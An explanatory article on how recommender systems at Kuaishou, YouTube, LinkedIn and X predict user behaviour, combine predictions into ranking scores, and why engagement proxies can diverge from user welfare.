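# Optimising for Engagement: How Adaptive Systems Predict and Reward Use, and How This Goes Wrong

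## What adaptive systems optimise, and what engagement is

Adaptive systems are programs that adjust what they present to each user based on what that user and similar users did before. Social feeds and video apps adapt which posts and clips they show, games adapt their difficulty, learning and health apps adapt the timing of exercises and reminders, and chatbots adapt their replies. The companies that run these systems often tune them to increase some measure of use, such as minutes watched or days with a visit. This is called engagement optimisation, and the dispute about it is over how closely such measures track what is good for users.

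### The loop

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, is a convenient example because its engineers have published much of the design. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo et al., 2023) describes what happens each time a user's phone requests more videos. The system gathers the user's age, gender and location, the videos from the last three requests and the user's reactions to them, the circumstances of the request, and the features of the candidate videos. Eight models predict eight kinds of reaction to every candidate. Another component weights each prediction, and the system sends the six videos with the highest weighted totals to the phone. The user watches some, swipes past others and perhaps likes one.

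A formula then combines the recorded reactions into a single number by adding the seconds watched to the number of likes, follows, comments and shares. Suppose the six clips hold the user for 12, 3, 45, 8, 0 and 20 seconds and earn one like and one follow. The number is 88 + 2 = 90. A like counts the same as one extra second of watching. Training adjusts the component that sets the weights so that later requests yield higher numbers and, in Kuaishou's case, so that users return to the app sooner.

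A little notation makes the loop general. A user *u* arrives in a context *x*, which is everything the system has on record about the user and the moment. The policy *π*, the rule for choosing, picks an action *a* = *π*(*x*). The user gives a response *y*. A formula turns *y* into a reward signal *r*, the number that training is meant to make large, and an update changes *π*. The next request meets a changed policy and a context that now includes *y*. Where the response has several parts, engineers usually take a weighted sum,

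*r* = Σ *w<sub>b</sub>* *y<sub>b</sub>*,

in which *y<sub>b</sub>* is the response of type *b* and *w<sub>b</sub>* its weight; *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (2024) sets out the reward for a short-video app in this form. Kuaishou's sum is the case where every weight is 1. Strictly, the action in Kuaishou's system is the set of eight weights and the six clips follow from it, but for most purposes it is simpler to think of the clips as the action.

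The update can be fast. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender built at ByteDance, the company that created TikTok. The system pairs each logged click or like with the information the model had at the time, and trains on each pair as it arrives. Every minute or so, it copies the parts of the model that have changed to the machines that serve users. The paper's reason for updating so often is that someone's interests can shift from one minute to the next.

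What an adaptive system shows people also changes them, and so changes how they respond next. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong et al., 2024) treats system and user as coupled dynamical systems, in which the output of each is the input of the other. In its toy model of boredom, a viewer with attention span *m* watches a video of quality *q* for a time *q* × *m*. The attention span then becomes 0.5*m* + *q*, so half of it fades at each step and good videos replenish it. If *q* stays at 1, attention span and watch time both settle at 2. If quality then drops to 0.5, watch time immediately falls to 1, but attention span also starts to shrink, so watch time keeps falling to 0.75, then 0.63, and eventually 0.5. A test that lasted one video would measure only two-thirds of the eventual loss.

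### Two meanings of "reward"

In machine learning, a reward is *r*, a number inside a computer that the user never sees, such as the 90 above. In game design, a reward is something the player gets, such as points, a badge or a notification that a friend has replied. The first is called a *reward signal* here, and the second a *user reward*. Both often occur in the same loop. When a language app decides whether to award a badge tonight, the badge is both the user reward and the action *a*, and the reward signal may be whether the learner opens the app tomorrow.

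The loop fits systems that look quite unlike a video feed:

| System | Context *x* | Action *a* | Response *y* | Possible reward signal *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | viewing history, time of day | posts or clips to show | watch time, likes, shares | weighted sum of responses |
| Game | recent wins and losses | difficulty of the next level | playing on or quitting | minutes played |
| Learning app | past answers, days since last lesson | exercise, badge or reminder | lesson finished or ignored | return the next day |
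| Health app | today's activity, time of day | a prompt, or silence | steps walked afterwards | step count |
| Chatbot | the conversation so far | a reply | rating, further messages | predicted approval |

In some of these a learning algorithm does the updating. In others the designers do it by hand, after an experiment.

### Engagement, retention and welfare

Engagement is recorded user behaviour on a service, such as clicks, likes, replies, watch time and return visits. Retention is whether a user comes back, which companies usually measure after a day, a week or a month. Specialists define these terms slightly differently. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, limits "engagement" to actions on a single item and treats retention as a separate measure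 of the user's choice to visit at all. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines engagement as behaviours that arise in the normal course of use and that people *think* correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else. This definition excludes survey answers and requires only that people believe in the correlation, which may not exist.

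Engineers decide where to set the threshold. *RECAP* (2026), a paper on short-video recommendation, uses a production system's rule that a view is "effective" if it lasts more than seven seconds or reaches the end of the video. Under this rule, a five-second clip watched to the end counts, and so does a ten-minute lecture that the viewer abandons after eight seconds.

User welfare, called utility in formal models, is how good the use is for the user, by the user's own considered judgement. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) defines considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and sufficient self-control. Logs of behaviour don't contain those choices, so a service meant to raise welfare has to optimise a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one it cannot measure directly.

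Proxies can mislead in mundane ways. Stray and colleagues observe that if older people read more slowly, time spent on an article will overstate how satisfied they are. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "measurement gap" for the difference between the behaviour a system records and the preference behind it. On YouTube Shorts, the paper points out, a long watch may come from enjoyment or from passivity, and a short one may mean dislike or quick satisfaction. Raw watch time also depends heavily on the video's length, while the share of the video watched tends to favour short videos.

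Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four things that saying a platform "maximises engagement" could mean. A company may set the number of daily users as its overall goal. It may judge a team's work over six to twelve months by comparison with a group of users who never received the team's changes. It may decide whether to launch a feature based on a week or two of clicks. Or its ranking formula may include the estimated probability that a given user will click on a given item. A company can do the last of these while pursuing a different overall goal, so evidence about its ranking formula does not establish what that goal is.

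### Why services measure behaviour

Behavioural data is plentiful and arrives quickly. Stray and colleagues say there is many orders of magnitude more of it than surveys or paid raters can provide, since every user produces it all the time and only a small fraction ever see a questionnaire. Watch time is available within seconds, whereas even a return visit takes hours or days to show up and, as Cai and colleagues note, depends on outside events and the day of the week. People may take months to judge whether their evenings on an app were well spent.

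Behaviour is also fairly directly connected to revenue. Arab News reported that the longer people watch, the more advertising slots YouTube can sell, and attributed 70 percent of the site's watch time to recommendations, up from 40 percent in early 2014. Meta (2025) told investors that its recommendation systems had raised time spent by 5 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Threads in a single quarter, and that Reels, its short-video format, had an annual run rate of over $50 billion. Meta (2026) lists its ability to retain users and maintain engagement among the factors that could upset its forecasts. The connection is looser elsewhere. A subscription service earns nothing from an extra hour of viewing unless it helps to keep the subscriber, and Stray and colleagues caution that in many settings better content selection does not directly increase income.

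Engagement is still not a measure of welfare, and careful researchers don't treat it as one. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, estimates how much engagement the company's recommender adds. It makes no precise claim about consumer welfare because different mechanisms could produce the same choices but have different implications for welfare.

### Revealed and stated preference

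A service needs a further assumption to infer people's welfare from their behaviour. The usual one is revealed preference, the assumption from economics that what people do shows what they want. Stated preference is what people say they want when asked.

The assumption is often sound. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. She prefers chocolate, and the ice-cream parlour should sell it to her. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives an example where the assumption fails. A party guest absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been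 fine, but the host would have seen the same nearly empty bowl.

The host in this story has nothing to sell. Kleinberg and colleagues use the story to argue that a platform whose only aim was to make its users happy could go wrong in the same way if it inferred what they want from what they do. Their formal model of why this happens belongs with the theory of self-control.

Beshears and colleagues list conditions under which people's choices tend to diverge from their interests: passive choice, complexity, little personal experience, marketing, and costs and benefits that fall at different times. Passive choice is the most relevant to feeds. At four companies that changed the default for their retirement savings plans, between 25 and 43 percent of employees had joined six months after being hired when they had to sign up. When the company enrolled everyone and let them opt out, 86 to 96 percent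 were in the plan at the same point. The employees' interests are unlikely to have differed that much. *KuaiRand* (2022), a dataset of Kuaishou viewing, documents a similar difference between screens of one app. On one screen, users scroll through thumbnails and tap the video they want. On another, the video starts by itself, so there is no click to record and viewing time becomes an important signal of satisfaction. The next clip on that screen is a default, much like automatic enrolment, and a few seconds of watching may show little more than that the user had not yet swiped.

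Asking people what they want also has problems. Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018), in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, point out that answers change with how and when the question is asked. They ask whether a service should use the latest answer or an average over a day, a week or a year. Most of the paper is a fictional meeting at a technology company, where one executive defends engagement by arguing that people who keep watching cat videos evidently want cat videos, and that it would be patronising for anyone else to steer them towards poetry. The objection has some force, and it is a good reason to define welfare by the user's own considered judgement rather than an expert's list of worthwhile pursuits. But a service would still need a way to find out what that judgement is.

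### From star ratings to many predicted actions

Recommender research once worked mainly with stated preferences. In the Netflix Prize, which ran from 2006 to 2009 and offered a million dollars, teams competed to predict how many stars customers had given to films. According to Caltech's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, teams submitted predictions for 2.8 million ratings that Netflix had withheld, and a server calculated the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error. For example, errors of 0, 1 and 2 stars give √(5/3), or about 1.29. The score did not measure whether the predictions led customers to watch more films.

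YouTube is an example of the move to behavioural signals. According to YouTube, when work on its recommender began in 2008, the site ranked videos by popularity on a "Trending" page. Personal recommendations came to rely on clicks, but by 2011 the engineers had learned that clicking on a video did not mean watching it. Someone looking for Wimbledon highlights might open several promising thumbnails and find only fans talking about the match. In 2012 the company added watch time as a signal, and views immediately fell by 20 percent. YouTube told video makers in a post at the time that when viewers watch more, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found", which is the revealed-preference assumption. In the same post, YouTube promised more revenue. Cunningham and colleagues record that retention rose in the longer run, so watch time was at least a better proxy than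 clicks for whether people came back.

Watch time had its own weakness, because people can spend time on videos they don't value. YouTube's account gives the example of an engineer who stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed the algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it measures using surveys, shares, likes and dislikes, among other things. YouTube has also returned to star ratings through "valued watchtime", which counts only videos that viewers rate at four or five stars in a survey. Few viewers answer, so a model predicts the ratings the others would have given, as one of several predictions the system uses.

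By 2023, Kuaishou had eight models that together predicted watch time, short views, long views, likes, follows, forwards, comments and visits to a creator's page. All eight are behaviours rather than survey answers.

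## Predicting what a user will do

Kuaishou's eight predictions about each candidate video all come from records of what people did with earlier videos. An impression is one showing of one item to one user. It becomes a training example whose input is what the app had on record at the time, with a label for each action that is 1 if the user took that action and 0 otherwise.

### From impressions to probabilities

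*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes such labels for likes, comments, shares and "long dwell" (staying on a post beyond a set time). Most impressions end without a click, and LinkedIn keeps only a random tenth of those for training.

This thinning raises the apparent click rate. Suppose 1,000 impressions bring 50 clicks. Thinning keeps all 50 clicks but only about 95 of the 950 impressions without a click, so the click rate appears to be 50/145, or 34 percent. Multiplying the odds by 0.1 corrects this: 50/95 × 0.1 = 0.053, which corresponds to a probability of 5 percent. LinkedIn tests its models on unthinned data because thinning also makes them look more accurate than they are.

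For each type of action *b*, the model outputs a probability

*p<sub>b</sub>* = P(*y<sub>b</sub>* = 1 | *u*, *i*, *x*),

where *i* is the item, and *u* and *x* are the user and the context as before. The simplest model that does this is logistic regression. It adds up the features of the impression, each multiplied by a learned weight, and converts the total *z* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). A total of −3 gives 4.7 percent. If the user follows the author of the post and that feature adds 1 to the total, the probability rises to 11.9 percent.

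Training sets the weights by minimising cross-entropy loss, which for one example is

ℓ(*p*, *y*) = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)].

The log loss for a prediction of 5 percent is 3.00 if the user clicks and 0.05 if the user doesn't. When 5 percent of impressions lead to clicks, a model that always predicts 5 percent has an average loss of 0.199. Always predicting either 2 or 10 percent raises the average to 0.215. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the real frequency.

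Engineers then check calibration by grouping impressions by their predicted probability of a click. Of the impressions predicted at 5 percent, about 5 percent should end in a click. For a quantity such as watch time, Yang, Lv and colleagues (2026) write the condition in *DADF* as E[*Y* | *Ŷ*] = *Ŷ*, which means that videos with a predicted watch time of 20 seconds should be watched for 20 seconds on average.

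Calibration alone is a weak requirement. If users engage with 5 percent of posts, a model that predicts 5 percent for every post is perfectly calibrated but useless for ordering a feed. Engineers therefore also measure AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. *From Language to Behavior* (2026) treats even a 0.05 percent gain in AUC as meaningful in its production setting.

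A well-calibrated model can still make systematic errors. Kuaishou's watch-time predictor passed the calibration check, but Yang and colleagues found that it overestimated short viewings and underestimated long ones. Some of this error is unavoidable. If half of a group of indistinguishable viewers skip a clip at once and half watch for 60 seconds, the best single prediction is 30 seconds, which is too high for those who skip and too low for those who watch. The rest of the error came from information the model had not used. A second model that multiplied the first one's output by a correction factor cut the average error by 12.57 percent on production logs and raised time spent per device by 0.649 percent in the main ranking stage.

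### Retrieval and ranking

A large ranking model is too slow to score millions of items while someone waits for a feed to load. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes the usual solution, in which one model picks candidates and another ranks them.

The first stage, retrieval, usually uses embeddings, which are vectors (lists of numbers) that a neural network learns to assign to users and items. Items that suit a user get vectors pointing in a similar direction to the user's. If a user's vector is (0.9, 0.1), a post at (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, while a post at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.18. The system can compute item vectors in advance, so retrieval becomes a fast search for nearby vectors.

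PPC Land (2026) describes this design in the code that the social network X released in January 2026. One network encodes users and another encodes posts. A transformer then ranks the retrieved posts together with recent ones from accounts the user follows, estimating the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions on a post. These actions include liking, replying to, sharing and reporting the post, and blocking its author. A weighted sum of the 15 probabilities gives the post's ranking score. The code prevents candidate posts from influencing one another's predictions, so a post's score doesn't depend on what else is in the batch.

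The ranker can only order the posts that retrieval has found. LinkedIn's ranker typically scores 512 posts per request, and a post outside that set cannot appear, however much the member would have liked it.

### From logistic regression to transformers

Logistic regression treats each feature separately unless engineers add combinations by hand, such as "student, on a Sunday, video about exams". Deep neural networks learn combinations themselves. *EASformer* (2026) traces the main steps from Wide & Deep, which combined a component that memorises particular feature combinations with a network that generalises to new ones, to DIN, which weighted a user's past interests by their relevance to the candidate item. Multi-task networks then predicted several actions at once, using shared layers and a separate output for each action. Comments are rare and long dwells are common, so the shared layers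 can learn from dwells much of what helps predict comments.

Since 2024 the industry has been moving to transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, which process each item in a sequence using learned weights on the earlier items. LinkedIn's version takes a member's latest 1,000 logged impressions as a sequence that alternates between posts and the member's actions on them, and learns to predict the action for every post. To choose what to show, the system adds candidate posts to the end of the sequence and scores them together.

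The history made many hand-built features unnecessary, and Hertel and colleagues removed about 80 percent of them. They had to keep popularity counts, because one member's history can't show that a post has just become popular elsewhere. In controlled tests against the previous deep network, time spent rose by 2.10 percent and likes, comments and shares by 3.52 percent. Gains were largest among the most active members, while new members, who have little history, showed no significant change.

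Other companies report similar results. *TGR* (2026) describes how Tencent replaced a deep ranker that it had tuned for years in a video service. Over two weeks, the click rate rose by 3.57 percent, watch time by 1.29 percent and a three-day activity measure by 1.93 percent. *TransX Technical Report* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 6.02 percent rise in clicks in a LinkedIn application whose existing model already used behaviour sequences. The new system processes a user's history only when it changes, instead of at every request, which makes a larger model practical. Each company compares its new model with its own old one, so the percentages don't show whose system is best.

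The best architecture is still in dispute. Meta's HSTU, a transformer variant for recommendation, popularised treating the whole task as sequence prediction. *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) explains that, in this approach, retrieval means predicting the next item and ranking means predicting what the user will do with it. *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026) trains both outputs with cross-entropy, the same loss used in logistic regression. But accuracy fell when LinkedIn put HSTU layers into its feed model, and *From Language to Behavior* found that HSTU performed worse than a LLaMA-style transformer using a similar amount of compute.

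Predictions improve slowly as models get larger and train with more computation. At LinkedIn, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 0.0093 to the AUC for long dwell. In *SORT* (2026), a plain transformer with 144 million parameters reached an AUC of 0.7485 on one measure, compared with 0.7424 for one with 3 million. General knowledge of the world has been less useful. LinkedIn described posts and members in words to a language model and had it predict whether the member would click, but it never beat the existing ranker online. This was partly because the model handled numbers such as like counts poorly, and partly because text poorly conveys how close two members are.

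### Predicting watch time

Watch time is a quantity, and a classifier outputs a probability. YouTube's 2016 ranking model got round this with weighted logistic regression. Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, give the derivation. Clicked impressions are the positive examples, and each counts in the loss as many times as the viewer watched minutes. Unclicked impressions count once. With *N* impressions and *k* clicks, the odds that minimise the loss are

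*p*/(1 − *p*) = Σ *T<sub>i</sub>* / (*N* − *k*),

where *T<sub>i</sub>* is the watch time after click *i*.

Suppose 1,000 impressions lead to 50 clicks, each followed by 4 minutes of watching. The positive examples have a total weight of 200 and the negative ones 950, so the model learns odds of 200/950 = 0.21. This is close to the true average watch time of 200/1,000 = 0.20 minutes per impression, so a yes-or-no classifier can be used to estimate watch time. In general, the odds equal the expected watch time per impression divided by one minus the click rate, so they overestimate watch time by about 5 percent when the click rate is 5 percent and by about 1 percent when it is 1 percent.

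The method depends on clicks being rare, and an app that plays videos automatically has no clicks to count. Zhan and colleagues adapted it for Kuaishou by treating the longest 40 percent of viewings as positive. The odds then overestimate watch time by a factor of 1/0.6, or 1.67, and need a further correction. In their offline test, the adapted method had a larger average error than a model that predicted watch time directly (65.7 against 28.2), but it put pairs of videos in the right order slightly more often (69.4 percent against 68.4), which matters more for a feed. It also produced 0.184 percent more watch time in a live test.

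A single predicted watch time leaves out how much watch times vary. In *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction*, Gulevskaia, Trapeznikov and colleagues (2026) show that watch times on the Russian network VK cluster near zero, with further peaks for partial and complete views and a long tail. Their model first estimates the probability of a quick skip and then fits separate curves to skips and to real viewing. Suppose a viewer has a 60 percent chance of skipping after about 2 seconds and otherwise watches for about 30 seconds. The expected time is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 30 = 13.2 seconds, but this viewer will hardly ever stop at 13 seconds. With the whole distribution, a service can also estimate the chance of a complete view.

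### Correcting for the length of the video

Watch time depends heavily on a video's length, so a system that ranks by expected seconds will favour long videos, collect more data on them and train on that data. Zhan and colleagues found that Kuaishou's impressions shifted towards longer videos over 11 months. Their comparison has no control group, and creators may also have begun to post longer videos, but such a feedback loop would shift impressions in the same direction.

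Their correction works in four steps:

1. Sort the training videos into groups of similar length.
2. Replace each watch time by its rank within its group. Twenty seconds might beat 70 percent of viewings among half-minute clips but only 30 percent among five-minute videos, so the labels become 0.7 and 0.3.
3. Train one model on these labels for all groups.
4. At serving time, convert the predicted rank back into seconds using the distribution for the video's own group.

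In a 24-hour live test, a version of this method with 30 groups raised watch time by 0.746 percent over direct prediction, when a typical improvement at Kuaishou was around 0.1 percent. Likes, follows, shares and comments showed no significant change. The last step preserves much of the advantage of long videos, since a rank of 0.7 corresponds to far more seconds in a five-minute video than in a short clip. Zhan and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to stop video length from distorting the training while keeping its real effect on how long people watch.

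Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time*, object that ranking within groups treats every complete view as equally enthusiastic. Two people may both finish a 30-second video, one having had enough and the other wanting more. Zhao and colleagues assume that each viewer has a desired time *w<sup>c</sup>*, and that the log records only

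*w* = min(*w<sup>c</sup>*, *d*),

where *d* is the length of the video. In two public datasets, viewers who finished a video liked or forwarded it more often when it was long, which is what one would expect if finishing a short video takes less interest.

### Predicting return and churn

Predicting whether someone will come back raises a problem that clicks don't have, because on any given day some users simply haven't returned *yet*. Survival analysis, which statisticians developed to study times until death or failure, deals with this through a hazard function. For daily data the hazard is

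*h*(*t*) = P(first return on day *t* | no return before day *t*),

and the share of users still away after day *t* is

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t*)).

Suppose 1,000 people close an app. On day 1, 400 return, so the hazard is 0.4. Of the remaining 600, 180 return on day 2, a hazard of 0.3. That leaves 420, but 120 of them closed the app only two days ago, so their third day isn't in the log yet. Of the other 300, 60 return on day 3, a hazard of 0.2. The estimated share still away after three days is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 33.6 percent. Counting the 120 as still away after day 3 would give 36 percent, and excluding them from all three days would give 27 percent.

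To personalise the estimate, engineers can treat each day of absence as one example, labelled 1 if the user returned that day and 0 if not. They then train a classifier on these examples with cross-entropy, as before. The inputs might include the length of the last session or whether the app sent a reminder. Churn is then an absence longer than a chosen limit. Differences in the daily hazard add up over time. With a constant hazard of 0.5, fewer than 1 percent of users are still away after a week, compared with 48 percent at a hazard of 0.1.

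### Where the data mislead

All these models learn from logs shaped by the service's own choices. The simplest example is a post's position in the feed. Suppose 90 percent of users see the first post and 30 percent see the tenth, and 10 percent of those who see either post click on it. Then 9 percent of all users will click on the first post and 3 percent on the tenth. A model that ignores position will rate the first post three times as appealing as the tenth, so the service will put it first again the next day.

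Selection bias leaves some items with no labels at all. The LinkedIn system described by Xu and colleagues scores between 500 and 1,200 candidates per request, but only those it shows can produce labels. If the model wrongly gives cookery videos a low score for some user, the system won't show that user any, and the log will contain no data to correct the mistake.

A standard remedy is inverse-propensity weighting, which counts each example in inverse proportion to its chance of getting into the data:

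*L* = (1/*N*) Σ (*s<sub>i</sub>*/*e<sub>i</sub>*) ℓ(*p<sub>i</sub>*, *y<sub>i</sub>*).

Here *N* is the number of candidates, *s<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the system showed candidate *i* and 0 if it didn't, and *e<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the system would show candidate *i*. For position bias, *e<sub>i</sub>* is instead the probability that the user looked at candidate *i*.

The same weighting works for a click rate. Suppose a service has 1,000 comedy candidates and 1,000 travel candidates. It shows each comedy candidate with probability 0.5 and gets 50 clicks from 500 impressions. It shows each travel candidate with probability 0.05 and gets 10 clicks from 50 impressions. The raw click rate is 60/550, or 10.9 percent. The weighted estimate is (50/0.5 + 10/0.05)/2,000 = 15 percent, the average of comedy's 10 percent and travel's 20 percent. But each travel click counts 20 times, so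 one extra travel click by chance would raise the estimate by a percentage point. The formula also fails for items that had no chance of appearing, so the service needs some randomness in what it shows.

Late and rare responses are hard to learn from. Suppose 4 percent of impressions eventually lead to a follow, but only half of those follows come within an hour. A model trained on labels fixed after an hour will learn a rate of 2 percent. Waiting longer makes the labels more accurate but the model less current, which is a problem for a system such as ByteDance's that updates every minute. If the usual delay is stable, the service can instead divide the one-hour rate by the share of follows expected within an hour: 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. Rare actions provide too few examples. If one impression in 10,000 leads to a report, a million impressions contain about 100 reports, and chance alone will commonly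 move that count by 10 in either direction. Accuracy is also a poor measure for rare actions, because a model that never predicts a report would be right 99.99 percent of the time.

Transformers have introduced a subtler fault. Someone who lingers on one post is likely to linger on the next in the same session, and LinkedIn's model could use this pattern in training, where its input included the earlier reactions. When the system ranks a fresh feed, those reactions haven't happened yet. LinkedIn fixed the problem by shuffling the posts within each session during training.

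### Accuracy and welfare

Even if engineers solved all of these problems and had a model that gave the exact probability of every action, they couldn't tell from its predictions alone whether the use was good for the user. For example, half the people who watch a certain clip to the end might be glad they did, while the other half regret it. If the two groups swapped feelings but behaved as before, every label in the log would stay the same, and so would the loss and the trained model.

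Inferring welfare from behaviour requires an assumption, and Zhao and colleagues state theirs unusually clearly. They assume that viewers act rationally and stop when watching another second would make them worse off. On that assumption, the time a person wants to watch measures what the video is worth to them. The assumption fails for the party guest with the bowl of chips and for anyone who watches past the point of enjoyment.

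The live experiments can't settle the matter either, because they measure more of the same behaviour. Beaupré, a YouTube director, acknowledged that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value," according to PPC Land.

An engineer can train the same network with the same loss on a different label, replacing "watched to the end" with "said afterwards that it was worth the time", as YouTube does with its survey ratings. The model then predicts stated preference, but selection bias returns in a new form, since the people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. Inverse-propensity weighting applies here too, with *e<sub>i</sub>* as the probability that a user answers, but it can't recover the views of people who never answer.

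## Turning predictions into a ranking score

A model that predicts 15 actions gives every post 15 probabilities, and the post most likely to earn a reply may not be the one most likely to earn a like. A feed needs a single order, so many services multiply each prediction by a weight and add up the results:

score = Σ *w<sub>b</sub>* *p<sub>b</sub>*.

As before, *p<sub>b</sub>* is the predicted probability of action *b* and *w<sub>b</sub>* is its weight. Actions that suggest dislike, such as hiding a post, blocking its author or reporting it, get negative weights. The sum can also include predicted amounts as well as probabilities. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) quotes a formula from leaked TikTok documents that adds the weighted probabilities of a like, a comment and a play to a weighted expected playing time.

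If the predictions are calibrated, the score is the expected value of Σ *w<sub>b</sub>* *y<sub>b</sub>*, the weighted sum of what the user does. Calibration matters more here than when a service ranks by one action. A model that doubles every reply probability still ranks posts correctly by likelihood of a reply, but in a weighted sum the same error has the same effect as doubling the weight on replies. Doubling every weight leaves the ranking unchanged, so only the ratios between weights matter.

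### X's published weights

In 2023, when X was still called Twitter, it took the unusual step of publishing its weights for ten behaviours. According to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, a like counted half as much as a retweet, while a reply that the post's author engaged with counted 75 times as much as a retweet. These numbers soon went out of date, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* notes that the company had already changed the published file once.

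The code that X released in January 2026 contained the formula without the numbers, which, as helloai, in *X just open sourced its algorithm*, pointed out, sat in a module that X had held back. Researchers told Engadget, for *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), that the release gave little help to anyone trying to understand the feed. An update in May added parts such as the system that places advertisements. The weights followed on 13 August, in a release that made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), an agency's guide to the release, lists these values among others:

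| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sharing by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Opening a link in the post | 0.2 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Visiting the author's profile | 0 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
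| Reporting the post | −234 |

Suppose X has two posts to rank for one viewer, and only likes, replies and reports matter. The probabilities here are invented:

| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.03 | 0.150 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.023 | 0.0003 | −0.070 |
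| Score | | | 0.052 | | 0.100 |

Post B ranks first because of its predicted replies, although the viewer is less than half as likely to like it and three times as likely to report it. If B's report probability doubled to 0.0006, its score would fall to 0.030 and A would rank first.

### Why one report doesn't cancel 468 likes

The formula uses the probability that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports the post has received. People were therefore wrong to conclude, soon after the August release, that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). According to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, X's engineers explained this in a comment they added to the code on 14 August, which also says that reports are on average over 1,000 times less likely than likes. At those average rates, the report term subtracts less than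 0.234 points for every 0.5 that the like term adds.

An actual report affects ranking indirectly by becoming a training label, and the model may then predict more reports from people who behave like the person who made it. Antipov adds that X uses a negative reaction for ranking only if the person came across the post in their home feed, so a group that opens a post from a chat link and reports it together shouldn't have the same effect. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, another reading of the code, warns that coordinated reports could still influence moderation and other systems outside the formula.

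Because the score is an expected value, ranking a feed by it counts one extra report as heavily as the loss of 468 likes, over many showings of many posts.

*X published the real rules of reach* cites a comment in the code explaining that the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often it happens, so they don't rank actions by value alone. Antipov's headline says that copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like, which is true of the weights. But a 0.05 percent chance that a viewer copies the link adds only 0.01 points to a post's score, while a 10 percent chance of a like adds 0.05. Viewing time has a weight of only 0.004, but if the model's output is in plain seconds, an expected 20 seconds adds 0.08 points, more than Post A's whole score in the example.

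### Adjustments after the sum

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes five steps that X uses to change the scores again before it orders the feed. The first compresses negative scores into a narrow band just above zero, which keeps those posts in order but below all the others. Another can lift a post with fewer than 1,000 impressions, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around 15th or 16th place, so that new authors get some exposure.

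The third step reduces the scores of repeated posts by the same author. The *n*th post keeps a share

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5<sup>*n*−1</sup>

of its score, which gives 100 percent for the first post, 62.5 percent for the second and 43.75 percent for the third. Then X multiplies the score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the author. Replies and reposts from followed accounts get the same reduction. Finally, a diversity step moves similar posts apart.

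These multipliers can reverse the order set by the predictions. If Post B comes from a stranger, its score drops from 0.100 to 0.075, still above Post A's 0.052. If it is also the stranger's second post in the batch, its score drops to 0.047, below Post A's.

### How companies choose the weights

Milli and colleagues report that product and engineering staff usually choose the weights, using A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement. In an A/B test, the company assigns users at random to the old weights or the new ones and compares the groups. Staff can't test every combination, because even ten weights with five possible values each give 9.8 million combinations, so they have to guess which few are worth trying.

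Tuning the weights to improve retention is even slower. Suppose 60 percent of users return in the fourth week and a new set of weights would raise this to 60.1 percent. A standard test would need about 3.8 million users in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and it would take a month. To address this, Kuaishou uses the learning algorithm described earlier to set the weights, and rewards it partly for quicker returns to the app.

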